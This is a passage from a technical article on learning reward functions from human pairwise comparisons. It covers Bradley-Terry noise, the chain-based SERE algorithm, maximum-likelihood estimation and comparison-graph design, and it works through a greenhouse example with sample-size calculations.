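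The worst case improves if people can instead say whether one day is better than a second by more than a third is better than a fourth. With such questions, Kane and colleagues can sort A + B in on the order of n·log² n steps, close to the number needed to sort the two lists separately. Their general result also covers longer days, and for H hours the number of steps is on the order of nH·log(nH)·log M, where M is the number of different comparisons. Since log M grows in proportion to H·log n, the total grows roughly with the square of H instead of exponentially. But a person would have to keep four days in mind and judge how strong two preferences are, which is probably much harder than picking the better of two days.

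### Why an order may not determine the best policy

Finding the entire compatible set reveals only the order of the trajectories. If there are two options and days last one hour, the rewards (0, 1) and (0, 0.01) rank the options the same way, so both belong to the same compatible set. The Hausdorff distance between the learned set and the true set is zero, but the set doesn't show whether the second option is much better than the first or only slightly better.

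In an environment without randomness this is harmless for choosing a policy, because the agent can simply follow the best trajectory available from its starting state. Random outcomes change that. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a coin flip that pays either 0 or a top prize:

| Top prize | Order of the outcomes | Average of the coin flip | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 < 1 < top prize | 0.75 | Sure reward |
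| 10 | 0 < 1 < top prize | 5 | Coin flip |

Error-free comparisons of the three outcomes give the same answers in both rows. If the prize is 1.5 but the agent assumes 10, the agent loses 0.25 on average. If the prize is 10 but the agent assumes 1.5, the agent loses 4 on average.

How well error-free comparisons of fragments of behaviour determine the sizes of rewards depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give the limits (Theorem 3.10). Even in the best case, the comparisons cannot determine the scale of the rewards or the rewards of impossible transitions. In the worst case, they may also fail to detect changes that preserve the order of the individual rewards and keep zero rewards at zero. Zero rewards must stay at zero because comparing a transition with an empty fragment shows whether its reward is positive, negative or zero.

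Both limits occur in very small environments. In one, a single state has two actions with rewards 1 and 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. Taking the first action twice returns 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once. Only rewards in the same ratio preserve this tie, so comparisons determine the rewards up to scale. In the other environment, the agent earns a positive reward for leaving the first state, then stays in a second state forever with a reward of zero. Any positive value for the first reward gives the same order of fragments, so comparisons cannot determine its size.

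Comparing longer trajectories can therefore give information about the sizes of rewards that comparing single outcomes can't. If the sure reward and the top prize were available every hour and kept their values, a person could compare five hours of the sure reward, worth 1 each hour, with one hour of the top prize followed by four hours of 0. They would choose the trajectory with the top prize if the prize were worth 10, but not if it were worth 1.5.

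Skalse and colleagues prove that the order of whole episodes that begin in an initial state never determines the reward's scale, the rewards of unreachable transitions, or potential shaping with the same potential at all initial states (Theorem 3.11). This is the minimum ambiguity. They note that in some environments, other changes to the reward also preserve the order, and they leave the exact extent open.

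If people compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over episodes, and always prefer the one with the higher expected return, the ambiguity about sizes shrinks to a single unknown scale. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, such preferences determine the return of every episode up to an added constant and a positive multiplier. Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 3.12 that these preferences determine the reward function up to the three changes listed in Theorem 3.11.

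For example, a person can choose between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a gamble that gives the top prize with probability p and otherwise gives 0. They are indifferent at p = 0.67 if the prize is 1.5 and at p = 0.10 if it is 10. The learner can locate this p to within 1/1,024 by halving the range of possible values with each of ten answers.

In the greenhouse, the learner could first find the best and worst pair of each hour. Starting from the worst possible day, it would then replace the pair at one hour with a better one and search for the gamble between the best and worst days that the grower finds equally attractive. Ten questions about each of the 40 possible replacements make 400 answers. Because the best day earns 20 more than the worst, these answers would place each reward within about 0.02 of its true distance from the worst pair of the same hour, once the scale is fixed. The learner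 needs so few answers because it only estimates the sizes approximately and doesn't try to resolve every near-tie. But it has to assume that the grower weighs gambles by their expected return, as well as adding up hourly rewards.

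## Recovering every reward from noisy answers with a chain of comparisons

A grower who sometimes makes mistakes is easier to learn from than one who never does, if the learner knows how the mistakes depend on the rewards. With error-free answers, a learner that fixes its questions in advance needs about 1.04 billion different comparisons to cover every possible greenhouse. If the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, 40 different comparisons are enough, because the frequency of each answer shows how far apart two rewards are. The learner must repeat those 40 questions many times, and Drago and colleagues work out which ones to choose and how often to ask them.

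### Solving a chain when the probabilities are known

To show how the method works, we first assume, unrealistically, that the learner can see the exact probability p of each answer. If two trajectories differ at only one hour, the inverse sigmoid of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals the difference between their rewards at that hour.

Take a one-hour day with four of the greenhouse's state-action pairs: mild idle, mild vent, cold heat and cold vent. The grower prefers each one to the next with probability 0.731, 0.622 and 0.881. This gives three equations:

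r(mild idle) − r(mild vent) = ln(0.731/0.269) = 1.0

r(mild vent) − r(cold heat) = ln(0.622/0.378) = 0.5

r(cold heat) − r(cold vent) = ln(0.881/0.119) = 2.0

There are four unknowns, but no comparison can determine the additive constant, so the learner sets the reward for cold vent to 0. Working upwards, it gets 2.0 for cold heat, 2.5 for mild vent and 3.5 for mild idle. The true rewards are 0.5, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0, each 0.5 higher than the learner's value.

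These three comparisons form a chain that links each option to the next. With exact probabilities, the learner could instead compare cold heat with each of the other three options. Any n − 1 comparisons are enough if they connect all n options in the comparison graph, where options are nodes and comparisons are edges. Such a set is called a spanning tree, and a chain is a spanning tree without branches.

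Each probability supplies only one equation, so the minimum number of different comparisons the learner needs over H hours is H(n − 1) (Theorem 5.1).

### Why near-ties are informative

In practice the learner sees only answers. It asks each question many times and uses the share of answers that favour the first option as its estimate of p. Suppose it asks each of the three questions 100 times, with these results:

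| Comparison | True p | True gap | Answers for the first option | Estimated gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild idle or mild vent | 0.731 | 1.0 | 70 of 100 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Mild vent or cold heat | 0.622 | 0.5 | 65 of 100 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| Cold heat or cold vent | 0.881 | 2.0 | 91 of 100 | 2.31 | +0.31 |

Each share is off by about three percentage points, but the error in the last gap is more than twice as large as the error in the middle one. The reason is the slope of the inverse sigmoid:

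d/dp ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

A small error e in the probability p therefore causes an error of about e/(p(1 − p)) in the gap. This is 4e for an exact tie (p = 0.5), 9.5e at p = 0.881 and 57e at p = 0.982.

A lopsided question has a partial compensation, because its share varies less from sample to sample. After m answers, the standard error of the share (the typical size of its random error) is √(p(1 − p)/m). Dividing by p(1 − p) gives the standard error of the estimated gap:

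1/√(m·p(1 − p)).

The following table shows how many answers the learner needs for a standard error of 0.1, according to this approximation for large samples.

| True gap | p | p(1 − p) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 426 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 952 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 5,662 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | about 298,000 |

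When the gap is large, nearly every answer is the one the learner expected, and only the rare exceptions help it distinguish a gap of 4 from one of 5. If there are no exceptions, the estimated gap is infinite.

The quantity p(1 − p) measures how much information one answer gives about the gap. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) call it the intensity of a comparison in *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses the same measure to choose comparisons for language models, and recommends those with probabilities not too close to 0 or 1.

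Drago and colleagues find the result counterintuitive, since one might expect a person's clearest preferences to be the most informative, and suggest that it may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. But a similar effect exists without Bradley-Terry noise. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study a decision maker who is consistent but doesn't know all the facts, such as a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor treats if the probability of a heart attack is above some threshold, which depends on how the doctor weighs treating a healthy patient against failing to treat an ill one. Decisions about patients who are certainly ill or certainly healthy don't reveal where this threshold lies. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to locate it is inversely proportional to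 the density of cases near it, and that no number is enough if every case is clear.

Comparing two distant pairs directly can measure the gap between them more precisely than a chain of near-ties, even though the same number of answers measures a small gap more precisely than a large one. Suppose the learner can use 8,000 answers to measure the distance between the best and the worst pair in the greenhouse, which is 4. If it divides them evenly among the eight links between neighbours, each 0.5 apart, the errors of the links combine to give a standard error of 0.18. If it compares the best and worst pairs directly 8,000 times, the standard error is 0.08.

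Kahle and colleagues prove that if a learner uses only n − 1 different comparisons, only a chain can minimise the joint uncertainty about all the rewards, which is a standard criterion for an optimal design. However, their conditions imply that for evenly spaced options, a chain beats designs with more comparisons only if neighbours are at least about 1.06 apart. In the greenhouse, the learner would do better to use some of its answers on pairs that are further apart.

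The best way to choose pairs also depends on how noisy the answers are. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated ways of choosing pairs for comparative judgement, a method of marking essays by comparing them. Choosing pairs by how uncertain their outcomes were recovered the ranking best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise level, a rule that tried to spread the estimated scores relative to their uncertainty did better. They aimed to recover the order of the items, which is easier than recovering the sizes of the rewards.

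### How many answers a given chain needs

Drago and colleagues summarise a set of comparisons by its index,

V = the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the comparisons,

which is at most 1/4. The four-option chain has an index of 0.105 because of its gap of 2.0. A chain that links all nine pairs of the greenhouse in order of reward has an index of 0.235.

Linking the options in order of reward always gives the highest possible index. For any gap between neighbours in this order, a spanning tree must include a comparison between an option above the gap and one below it, and their rewards differ by at least the size of the gap. Every spanning tree therefore includes a comparison at least as wide as the largest gap. Drago and colleagues write V* for this best index.

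Lemma 5.2 covers a learner that uses a fixed chain and knows its index. If the largest reward is at most of order n, the learner needs on the order of

n⁴ · H · ln(1/δ) / (ε²V²)

answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof works backwards from the permitted error.

With the last reward in the chain fixed, every other reward is a sum of gaps, so errors accumulate along the chain. The proof shows that the Euclidean length of the whole error vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most

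(2n/π) · √(n − 1) · (largest error in a gap).

To keep this below ε, the learner must estimate each gap to within an error of order ε/n^1.5. Converting a probability to a gap can multiply its error by up to 1/V, so the probabilities must be accurate to order εV/n^1.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, estimating a probability to within e takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/e² answers, which comes to n³·ln(1/δ)/(ε²V²) for each link. There are n − 1 links at each of H hours, which gives the remaining factor of nH.

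(The factor 2n/π should be slightly larger, because the proof uses the wrong matrix entry for the equation that fixes the last reward. For nine options the correction adds about 12% to the number of answers.)

Two factors in the lemma's upper bound are probably much too high. Hoeffding's inequality ignores that shares vary less when p is near 0 or 1. Accounting for this replaces V² with V for large samples, as in the table above. The proof also allows for every link's error to be as large as the worst one and have the same sign, whereas independent errors partly cancel. If we use standard errors and look only at the largest error in any reward, the total is closer to n²H/(ε²V), again ignoring logarithms.

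The lemma also proves something different from what the paper's definition of success requires. The definition measures the distance between the compatible set and the set of rewards that match the true probabilities of the chosen comparisons. For any chain, these two sets are identical, as the four-option example showed, so the distance is zero however few answers the learner collects. The definition, read literally, therefore ignores sampling error.

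The proof instead bounds the distance between the estimated reward and a true reward with the same constant. This is more useful because the Euclidean length of an error vector is never smaller than its largest entry, so the bound also limits the largest error over all state-action pairs. The proof allows a failure probability of δ for each hour separately, so guaranteeing accuracy for all H hours together requires replacing δ with δ/H, which only affects the logarithm.

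### Searching for a good chain

The best chain follows the order of the rewards, which the learner doesn't know at the start. Drago and colleagues therefore add a search procedure called λ-SQE (successive query elimination). It runs separately for each hour and begins with all n(n − 1)/2 comparisons between pairs, or 36 in the greenhouse. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Ask every surviving comparison once and update its estimated probability p̂.
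2. Put a confidence interval p̂ ± β(t) around each estimate, where t is the number of rounds so far and β(t) = √(ln(4n(n − 1)t²/δ)/(2t)). With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true probabilities in every round.
3. Find the highest and lowest values that p(1 − p) takes within each interval. These are the optimistic and pessimistic values of the comparison.
4. Find the spanning tree whose weakest comparison has the highest pessimistic value. To do this, the procedure goes through the comparisons from the lowest value upwards and deletes each one unless the deletion would split the graph.
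5. For each comparison outside this tree, find the best tree that includes it, using optimistic values. If even this tree has a lower index than the pessimistic index of the tree from step 4, discard the comparison.
6. Stop if only n − 1 comparisons remain, or if the best optimistic index is at most 1 + λ times the best pessimistic index.

The procedure discards lopsided comparisons first. A comparison's suboptimality gap Δ is the difference between V* and the highest index of any tree that includes the comparison. Lemma 5.3 shows that the procedure discards the comparison after on the order of ln(1/δ)/Δ² rounds. For example, mild idle and cold idle are 3 apart, so p(1 − p) is 0.045 and Δ is 0.235 − 0.045 = 0.190. With δ = 0.05, the proof guarantees that this comparison is gone after about 5,800 rounds. Mild idle and mild vent are only 1 apart, so Δ is 0.038 and the guaranteed number of rounds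 rises to about 178,000.

Setting λ = 0 asks for the exact best chain. By Theorem 5.4, the number of answers is then of order

(n − 1)·ln(1/δ)/Δ²_min + Σ ln(1/δ)/Δ²,

where the sum runs over the comparisons outside the best chain and Δ_min is the smallest of their gaps. The first term is the cost of the best chain's own comparisons, which the learner keeps asking until the last rival is gone.

Drago and colleagues note that this total grows without limit if any Δ approaches zero. Δ is often exactly zero. In the four-option example, the comparison between mild idle and cold heat has a gap of 1.5. A tree can use it in place of the link between mild idle and mild vent without lowering the index, because the weakest comparison is still the one with a gap of 2.0. The procedure can't discard a comparison that doesn't affect the index, so with λ = 0 it would never stop. The same thing happens whenever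 one gap between neighbours is larger than the distance between two options elsewhere that are two ranks apart.

A positive λ solves this problem by allowing a slightly worse tree. The paper defines a chain as λ-optimal if V ≤ (1 + λ)V*, but every chain satisfies this because no index exceeds V*. The intended condition is presumably V* ≤ (1 + λ)V. The tree from step 4 meets this condition when the procedure stops, since V* is at most the optimistic index, which is at most 1 + λ times the pessimistic one. With λ = 0.1, the tree's index is at least about 91% of the best.

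According to Theorem 5.5, the number of answers is then of order

Σ min{ ln(1/δ)/Δ² , (2 + λ)²·ln(1/δ)/(λ²V*²) },

summed over all the comparisons. The first term is the time it takes to discard a comparison, and the second is the time until the whole procedure stops. No comparison costs more than the smaller of the two.

Drago and colleagues describe the result as a chain, but with estimated probabilities the procedure can return a branching tree. This has little effect on the guarantee. In any spanning tree, the difference between two rewards is a sum of at most n − 1 gaps, so errors add up over no more gaps than they can in a chain.

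The search also wastes answers by asking every surviving comparison in every round. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration with Bottleneck Reward Function* (Du, Kuroki and Chen, 2021) studies the general problem of finding the structure whose weakest element is best, with spanning trees as one example. Its algorithm compares the leading structure with its most promising rival, finds the element in each that is most likely to be the weakest, and samples only the less certain of the two. The results are for elements whose average value the learner samples directly, so they would need some adaptation to apply to p(1 − p).

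### From the chain to the rewards

The complete algorithm, SERE (successive elimination reward estimation), has two phases. The first runs λ-SQE to choose a tree for each hour. The second repeats each chosen comparison on the order of n³·ln(1/δ)/(ε²V²) more times, using a cautious estimate of V from the first phase. SERE then converts the shares into gaps and solves the same equations as in the four-option example.

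Theorem C.1 adds up the two phases:

n⁴H(2 + λ)²·ln(1/δ) / (ε²(2 − 3λ/2)²V*²) + n²H(2 + λ)²·ln(1/δ) / (λ²V*²).

The first term comes from estimating the rewards. The second comes from the search and grows as λ shrinks. If λ is of order ε/n, the two terms are about the same size and the total is of order n⁴H·ln(1/δ)/(ε²V*²). Up to logarithmic and constant factors, this matches Lemma 5.2 for a learner that knows the best chain from the start.

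A learner could also skip the search and use any chain, so this doesn't show that the search is worthwhile. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two options differ by more than 1, and every comparison has p(1 − p) of at least 0.197. By the large-sample calculation, an arbitrary chain would then need at most 27% more answers per link than a chain of exact ties. If rewards range from 0 to 5, the worst possible link has p(1 − p) = 0.007 and needs more than 35 times as many answers as an exact tie. The search can therefore save many answers only when rewards are widely spread.

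### What the simulations found

Drago and colleagues tested the algorithm on random problems with equal numbers of states and actions (S = A = 3, 5 or 7) and a horizon of H = 5. They drew the rewards uniformly between 0 and R_max, with R_max equal to 1, 3 or 5, and averaged each result over five problems. They simulated all the answers with the Bradley-Terry model.

One experiment varied the permitted error ε and measured how well the best policy for the learned reward performed under the true reward. For S = A = 3, the average returns were:

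| ε | R_max = 1 | R_max = 3 | R_max = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5 and 1.0 | 3.576 | 10.727 | 17.878 |
| 2.5 | 3.575 | 10.727 | 17.878 |
| 5.0 | 3.573 | 10.726 | 17.857 |
| 7.5 | 3.572 | 10.723 | 17.847 |
| Optimal policy | 3.576 | 10.727 | 17.878 |

For S = A = 5, the learned policies matched the optimal return to three decimal places at every ε.

An error of 7.5 is larger than the range of rewards in these problems, so a guarantee at that level is uninformative. The policies were still almost perfect because the proof's formula sets the number of answers so high. For nine pairs and an index of 0.24, it gives about 3,900 answers per link even when ε is 7.5. With that many answers, the estimated distance between the two ends of the chain has a standard error of only 0.09.

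Drago and colleagues say that the learned rewards differed from the true ones by much less than ε. But their tables show only the policies' returns, which don't directly measure the rewards' accuracy over all states and actions.

A second experiment counted the rounds before λ-SQE stopped. For S = A = 3, the averages were:

| R_max | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,300 | 960 | 590 | 342 |
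| 3 | 38,300 | 4,928 | 2,120 | 900 |
| 5 | 191,250 | 31,088 | 12,870 | 4,560 |

Larger rewards spread the options out, making the answers more predictable and lowering the best index. Depending on the hour, the best index was between 0.243 and 0.247 at R_max = 1 and between 0.138 and 0.188 at R_max = 5. The search also slows down because lopsided comparisons require a much better estimate of p to determine p(1 − p) precisely. When two options are almost tied, a rough estimate is enough because p(1 − p) is nearly flat around p = 1/2. The averages for large rewards are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval around the average of 191,250 is plus or minus 234,407.

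Each round includes a question for every surviving comparison, so these figures understate the number of answers. With nine pairs, a round has between 8 and 36 questions. If the search for a single hour needed the average 4,300 rounds at R_max = 1 and λ = 0.1, it would take at least 34,400 answers. At R_max = 5, it would take up to 6.9 million.

Larger problems needed fewer rounds, because neighbouring options are closer together when there are more of them in the same range. At R_max = 5 and λ = 0.1, the average number of rounds fell from 191,250 for S = A = 3 to 25,550 for S = A = 5 and 10,200 for S = A = 7. But the first round has 300 questions for S = A = 5 and 1,176 for S = A = 7, so the total number of answers may not fall.

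The results favour a much less thorough search than the theoretical value of λ would give. At R_max = 5 and S = A = 3, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the number of rounds from 191,250 to 4,560, while the average index at any hour fell by at most 0.002. The theoretical value, ε/n, balances two worst-case bounds and is about 0.06 for nine pairs and ε = 0.5. The simulations suggest that such a small λ would require many more answers for a negligible improvement. Drago and colleagues did not compare SERE with a learner that skips the search, so the simulations don't show whether the search reduces the total number of answers needed.

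### The proven bound in practice

The formula in the proof of Lemma 5.2 gives actual numbers. Take nine pairs, five hours, a permitted error of ε = 0.5, a failure probability of δ = 0.05 for each hour and an index of V = 0.24, which is close to the simulated values at R_max = 1. The number of answers for each link is

[8e·n²(n − 1)/(π²ε²V²)] · ln[12e·n²(n − 1)/(π²ε²V²δ)] ≈ 99,000 × 14.9 ≈ 1.48 million,

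where e = 2.718. For 40 links, the total is about 59 million answers, and this doesn't include the search for the chain. The previous line of the proof, before a final simplification, gives about 22 million.

The 59 million answers for learning 45 numbers to within 0.5 would take one person about 33 years of full-time work at four seconds each, which is about how long Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed per answer. For ε = 0.01, the smallest value in the simulations, the formula gives more than 200 billion answers.

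The number of answers needed is probably far smaller. With 1,000 answers per link, or 40,000 in total, the estimated distance between any two pairs at the same hour has a standard error of at most 0.18. After the learner removes the best constant, a reward can be off by more than 0.5 only if one of these distances is off by more than 1, which is over five standard errors. So if the learner already had a good chain and the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, these 40,000 answers, which take about 44 hours to collect, would be more than enough. The formula shows that the task is possible and how its difficulty grows, but it would be a poor guide to how much data to collect.

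The growth of the proven bound with n is a more serious obstacle. Going from 9 state-action pairs to 49 multiplies the bound by more than 1,000. The method treats each pair as a separate unknown, so an answer about one state gives no information about a similar state. It suits small tables, and the simulations used at most 49 pairs.

The calculations assume that each answer to a repeated question is an independent random draw, but a grower asked the same question 1,000 times will probably remember the previous answer. The learner can disguise the repetition by changing the four hours that the two trajectories share, which leaves the gap unchanged and gives 9⁴ = 6,561 versions of each question. It could also ask many people, if they all had the same rewards. People may find near-ties especially hard to judge, and some may not want to choose at all. Drago, Mussi and colleagues have since proposed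 a model for experts who find some trajectories incomparable, in *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The learner also has to know the function that turns reward gaps into probabilities. Suppose that 10% of answers are random and the learner doesn't know it. For a gap of 0.5, the probability of choosing the better option falls from 0.622 to 0.610, and the learner infers a gap of 0.45. For a gap of 4, it falls from 0.982 to 0.934, and the learner infers 2.6. More answers would only make the learner more confident in the wrong numbers. Chaining near-ties reduces the error, since eight links of 0.45 add up to 3.6, which is much closer to 4 than the direct estimate of 2.6.

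This kind of error shrinks the gaps without changing their order, so methods that need only a ranking are less affected. When Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of outcomes with random choices at a moderate noise level, the ranking's accuracy hardly changed.

The method still assumes that the learner can build trajectories at will, and it has been tested only with simulated people. Drago and colleagues leave to future work the case where the learner must produce trajectories by acting in the environment.

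## Estimating all rewards jointly and choosing which pairs to compare

The chain method turns each comparison into one reward gap and then adds up the gaps. It can't use answers about pairs outside the chain, although its search collects many of them. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit the Bradley-Terry model, picks the rewards that make all the answers together most probable. It works with many different sets of comparisons, so the learner also has to decide which pairs to compare.

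### Fitting all the answers at once

If the two trajectories in each comparison differ at only one hour, every hour is again a separate problem with n options. Suppose the learner compares options i and j m_ij times, and i wins Y_ij times. Maximum likelihood chooses the rewards r that maximise

Σ [ Y_ij · ln σ(r_i − r_j) + (m_ij − Y_ij) · ln σ(r_j − r_i) ],

where the sum runs over all compared pairs. This function is concave, which means that it has no lesser peaks where a search could get stuck. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, review the algorithms for finding the maximum, the oldest of which Zermelo published in 1929. At the maximum, every option's expected number of wins equals its observed number.

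In the four-option example, 70 of 100 answers favoured mild idle over mild vent, and 65 of 100 favoured mild vent over cold heat. These shares correspond to reward gaps of 0.85 and 0.62, which put mild idle 1.47 above cold heat. If the learner then compares those two directly and mild idle wins 84 times out of 100, that suggests a gap of 1.66, so no rewards fit all three shares exactly. The maximum-likelihood estimates of the first two gaps are 0.90 and 0.67, which add up to 1.57. Under these estimates, mild idle is expected to win 71.2 + 82.8 = 154 of its 200 comparisons, which equals the observed 70 + 84.

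If the compared pairs form a chain or any other spanning tree, the answers for different pairs cannot conflict, so maximum likelihood gives the same result as the chain method.

### When the estimate is unique and finite

As with the chain method, the comparison graph must be connected. If the learner compared the three mild pairs only with one another, and the other six only with one another, adding 5 to every mild reward would not change the probability of any answer. A connected graph leaves only the usual additive constant undetermined.

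Even in a connected graph, an option that wins or loses all its comparisons gets an infinite estimate. Ford showed in 1957 that the estimates are finite exactly when, however one divides the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten an option in the other group. In a chain, each option in a linked pair must therefore beat the other at least once. In a denser graph, an option that never loses to one rival can still get a finite estimate if it loses to another. The learner can also keep the estimates finite by penalising large rewards or adding a few imaginary answers to the data, but both methods shrink the estimated gaps between rewards.

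A connected graph of comparisons is enough only because the learner knows how reward gaps determine the probabilities of the answers. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) also considers noisy sorting, a model in which the chance of a correct answer doesn't depend on the size of the gap. It proves that under this model a connected graph can fail if it contains a large group of options that are never compared with one another. One example is a star, in which every comparison includes the same central option, so the answers would show only which options are better than the central one.

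### Short paths and small gaps

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes the error of a joint estimate by treating the comparison graph as an electrical network. Each compared pair is a resistor with resistance 1/(m·p(1 − p)), where m is the number of answers. For large samples, the variance of the estimated gap between two options is approximately their effective resistance, which is the resistance of the whole network measured between them.

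Errors accumulate along a chain of comparisons, just as resistances add in series. Adding a parallel route reduces the error, as it would reduce the resistance. With 100 answers per comparison, the route from mild idle to cold heat through mild vent gives a standard error of 0.31, and the direct comparison gives 0.26. Combining them gives 0.20.

Now take nine options with rewards equally spaced between 0 and R_max, and let the learner collect 8m answers in one of three ways. It can compare neighbours in a chain, with m answers for each of the eight links. It can compare the middle option with each of the other eight in a star, again with m answers each. Or it can spread the same total evenly over all 36 pairs. The table gives the approximate variance of the gap between the best and worst options, which is the least certain gap in all three designs. (These figures are calculated from the resistance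 formula and don't come from any of the papers.)

| R_max | Chain | Star | All 36 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32/m | 8.5/m | 4.5/m |
| 5 | 35/m | 28.5/m | 15.6/m |
| 10 | 46/m | 301/m | 60/m |

At R_max = 5, neighbours in the chain differ in reward by 0.625, so p(1 − p) is 0.227 and the variance summed over the eight links is 8/(0.227m) = 35/m. In the star, only two links separate the best option from the worst, but each spans a gap of 2.5, so p(1 − p) is 0.070 and the variance is 2/(0.070m) = 28.5/m.

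A good design therefore has to balance short paths against small gaps. The chain has the higher index at all three values of R_max, yet the star is more precise at two of them. The index measures only the weakest link, not the number of links between two options, so a learner that ranks designs by index alone, as the search procedure of Drago and colleagues does, can choose the worse one.

This doesn't conflict with Kahle and colleagues' result that only a chain can be the best set of n − 1 comparisons, because they use a different criterion. For a spanning tree, their measure of joint uncertainty depends on the product of m·p(1 − p) over all the links, which is also unaffected by the length of the paths.

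The chain separates close neighbours better than the star. At R_max = 5, the estimated gap between the two best options has a variance of 4.4/m in the chain and 23/m in the star. This matters if the goal is a correct ranking because, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) points out, an error reverses two options only if it exceeds the margin between them.

### How the shape of the graph limits accuracy

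Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, relate the error to the shape of the graph for all rewards within a given range. They use the graph's Laplacian, a matrix L built from the fraction w_ij of all answers that the learner spends on each pair. For any list e of errors in the n rewards,

eᵀLe = Σ w_ij (e_i − e_j)².

If e is the vector of reward errors, eᵀLe is the average squared error in the gaps that the learner compares. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no gap. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the lowest value of eᵀLe among error vectors whose entries sum to zero and whose squared entries sum to one.

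If λ₂ is small, the rewards can be far off while every compared gap is nearly right, so the answers provide little evidence of the error. This can happen in a chain because small errors in the gaps add up along it. It can also happen in a barbell, where a single comparison joins two densely compared groups. All the rewards in one group can be too high relative to the other, and only that one comparison would provide evidence of it. For nine options, λ₂ is 0.015 for a chain, 0.125 for a star and 0.25 when all pairs are compared.

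Shah and colleagues prove that with N answers in total, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most of order n/(λ₂N). No graph can guarantee an error below order n²/N. Stars, complete graphs and expanders (sparse graphs without bottlenecks) reach this limit. For a chain, the worst-case error is between order n³/N and n⁴/N, so a chain needs at least on the order of n times as many answers as a star for the same error. In simulations with a closely related model, complete graphs and stars had the lowest errors and chains and barbells the highest, consistent with the theory. For small samples, Shah and colleagues recommend a sparse expander, because comparing every pair even once takes n(n − 1)/2 answers.

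These results apply as n grows while the range of the rewards stays fixed. The constants depend on that range, and the worst-case error is infinite if the range is unbounded. This is why a star can be optimal in theory but much worse than a chain for nine options with R_max = 10.

### Bounds on the largest error

Accuracy over all state-action pairs requires bounding the largest error, which is harder than bounding the sum of squared errors.

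According to a September 2026 review by Fang and colleagues, Simons and Yao proved in 1999 that the largest error goes to zero as the number of options, n, grows, if the learner compares every pair. Later proofs covered random graphs that include each pair with a probability of order (log n)/n, or about n·log n comparisons in total. This is close to the minimum, because sparser random graphs tend to be disconnected. But these later proofs assume that every pair is equally likely to appear, and Fang and colleagues list a unified theory for uneven graphs as an open problem.

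Three of its four authors, Han and colleagues, presented a result for such graphs the following month. If the rewards span a range of κ, then with probability at least 1 − 1/n² the error in every gap is at most a constant times

√(e^κ · R_ij · log n) + e^κ · (log n)²/λ₂,

where R_ij is the effective resistance between options i and j. Here λ₂ belongs to a Laplacian that gives each pair a weight of m·p(1 − p). The first term is the ordinary random error of that gap. The second limits the effect of the sigmoid's curvature, which the resistance formula ignores. The theorem requires that κ stays bounded, that λ₂ grows faster than (log n)², and that n is sufficiently large.

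For rewards in a fixed range, this bound implies that a chain needs on the order of n²/ε² + n³/ε answers per hour for an error of ε, ignoring logarithms, while a star needs n/ε². Drago and colleagues proved a bound of order n⁴/ε² for the chain in Lemma 5.2.

### Why the smaller numbers are not guarantees

The resistance formula also gives the number of answers needed. Suppose a one-hour day has nine equally spaced options, R_max = 1, and the error in every reward must be at most 0.5 with 95% probability. The rewards meet this error limit if no gap is off by more than 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the learner allows for all 36 gaps, it needs about 330 answers per link in a chain and about 90 per link in a star. For the same chain, the formula in the proof of Lemma 5.2 gives about 1.4 million answers per link.

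The 1.4 million is a proven guarantee, while the 330 relies on an approximation that becomes accurate as m grows, and the calculation doesn't show how large m has to be. The approximation is probably good when options are nearly tied, but it can fail badly when the gaps are large. In the star with R_max = 10 and 100 answers per link, the formula gives a standard error of 1.7 for the gap between the best and worst options. But the best option is 5 above the middle one, so it has a 51% chance of winning all 100 comparisons, which would make its estimated reward infinite. The worst option is equally likely to lose all of its comparisons, so there is a 76% chance that at least one of the two estimates is infinite.

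The formula also uses the true answer probabilities, which the learner doesn't know when it chooses the comparisons. The theorem of Han and colleagues doesn't close the gap for nine options, because it leaves the constant unspecified and applies only to large n.

The best design depends on the unknown rewards, so the learner could choose its comparisons in stages. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of answers needed by learners that choose each pair after seeing the earlier answers. But these learners only have to find the k best options, which doesn't require accurate rewards for the others.

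### Designs for rewards that share features

So far, every state-action pair has had its own unknown reward. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of d known features, r(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a), the learner only has to estimate the d weights in θ. An answer about one state then gives information about every state with similar features. Shared weights can also link comparisons with no options in common, such as those about different prompts to a language model.

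Let x_k be the total features of the first trajectory in comparison k minus those of the second. The probability p_k that the person prefers the first is σ(θᵀx_k), and the Fisher information matrix is

I = Σ p_k(1 − p_k) · x_k x_kᵀ.
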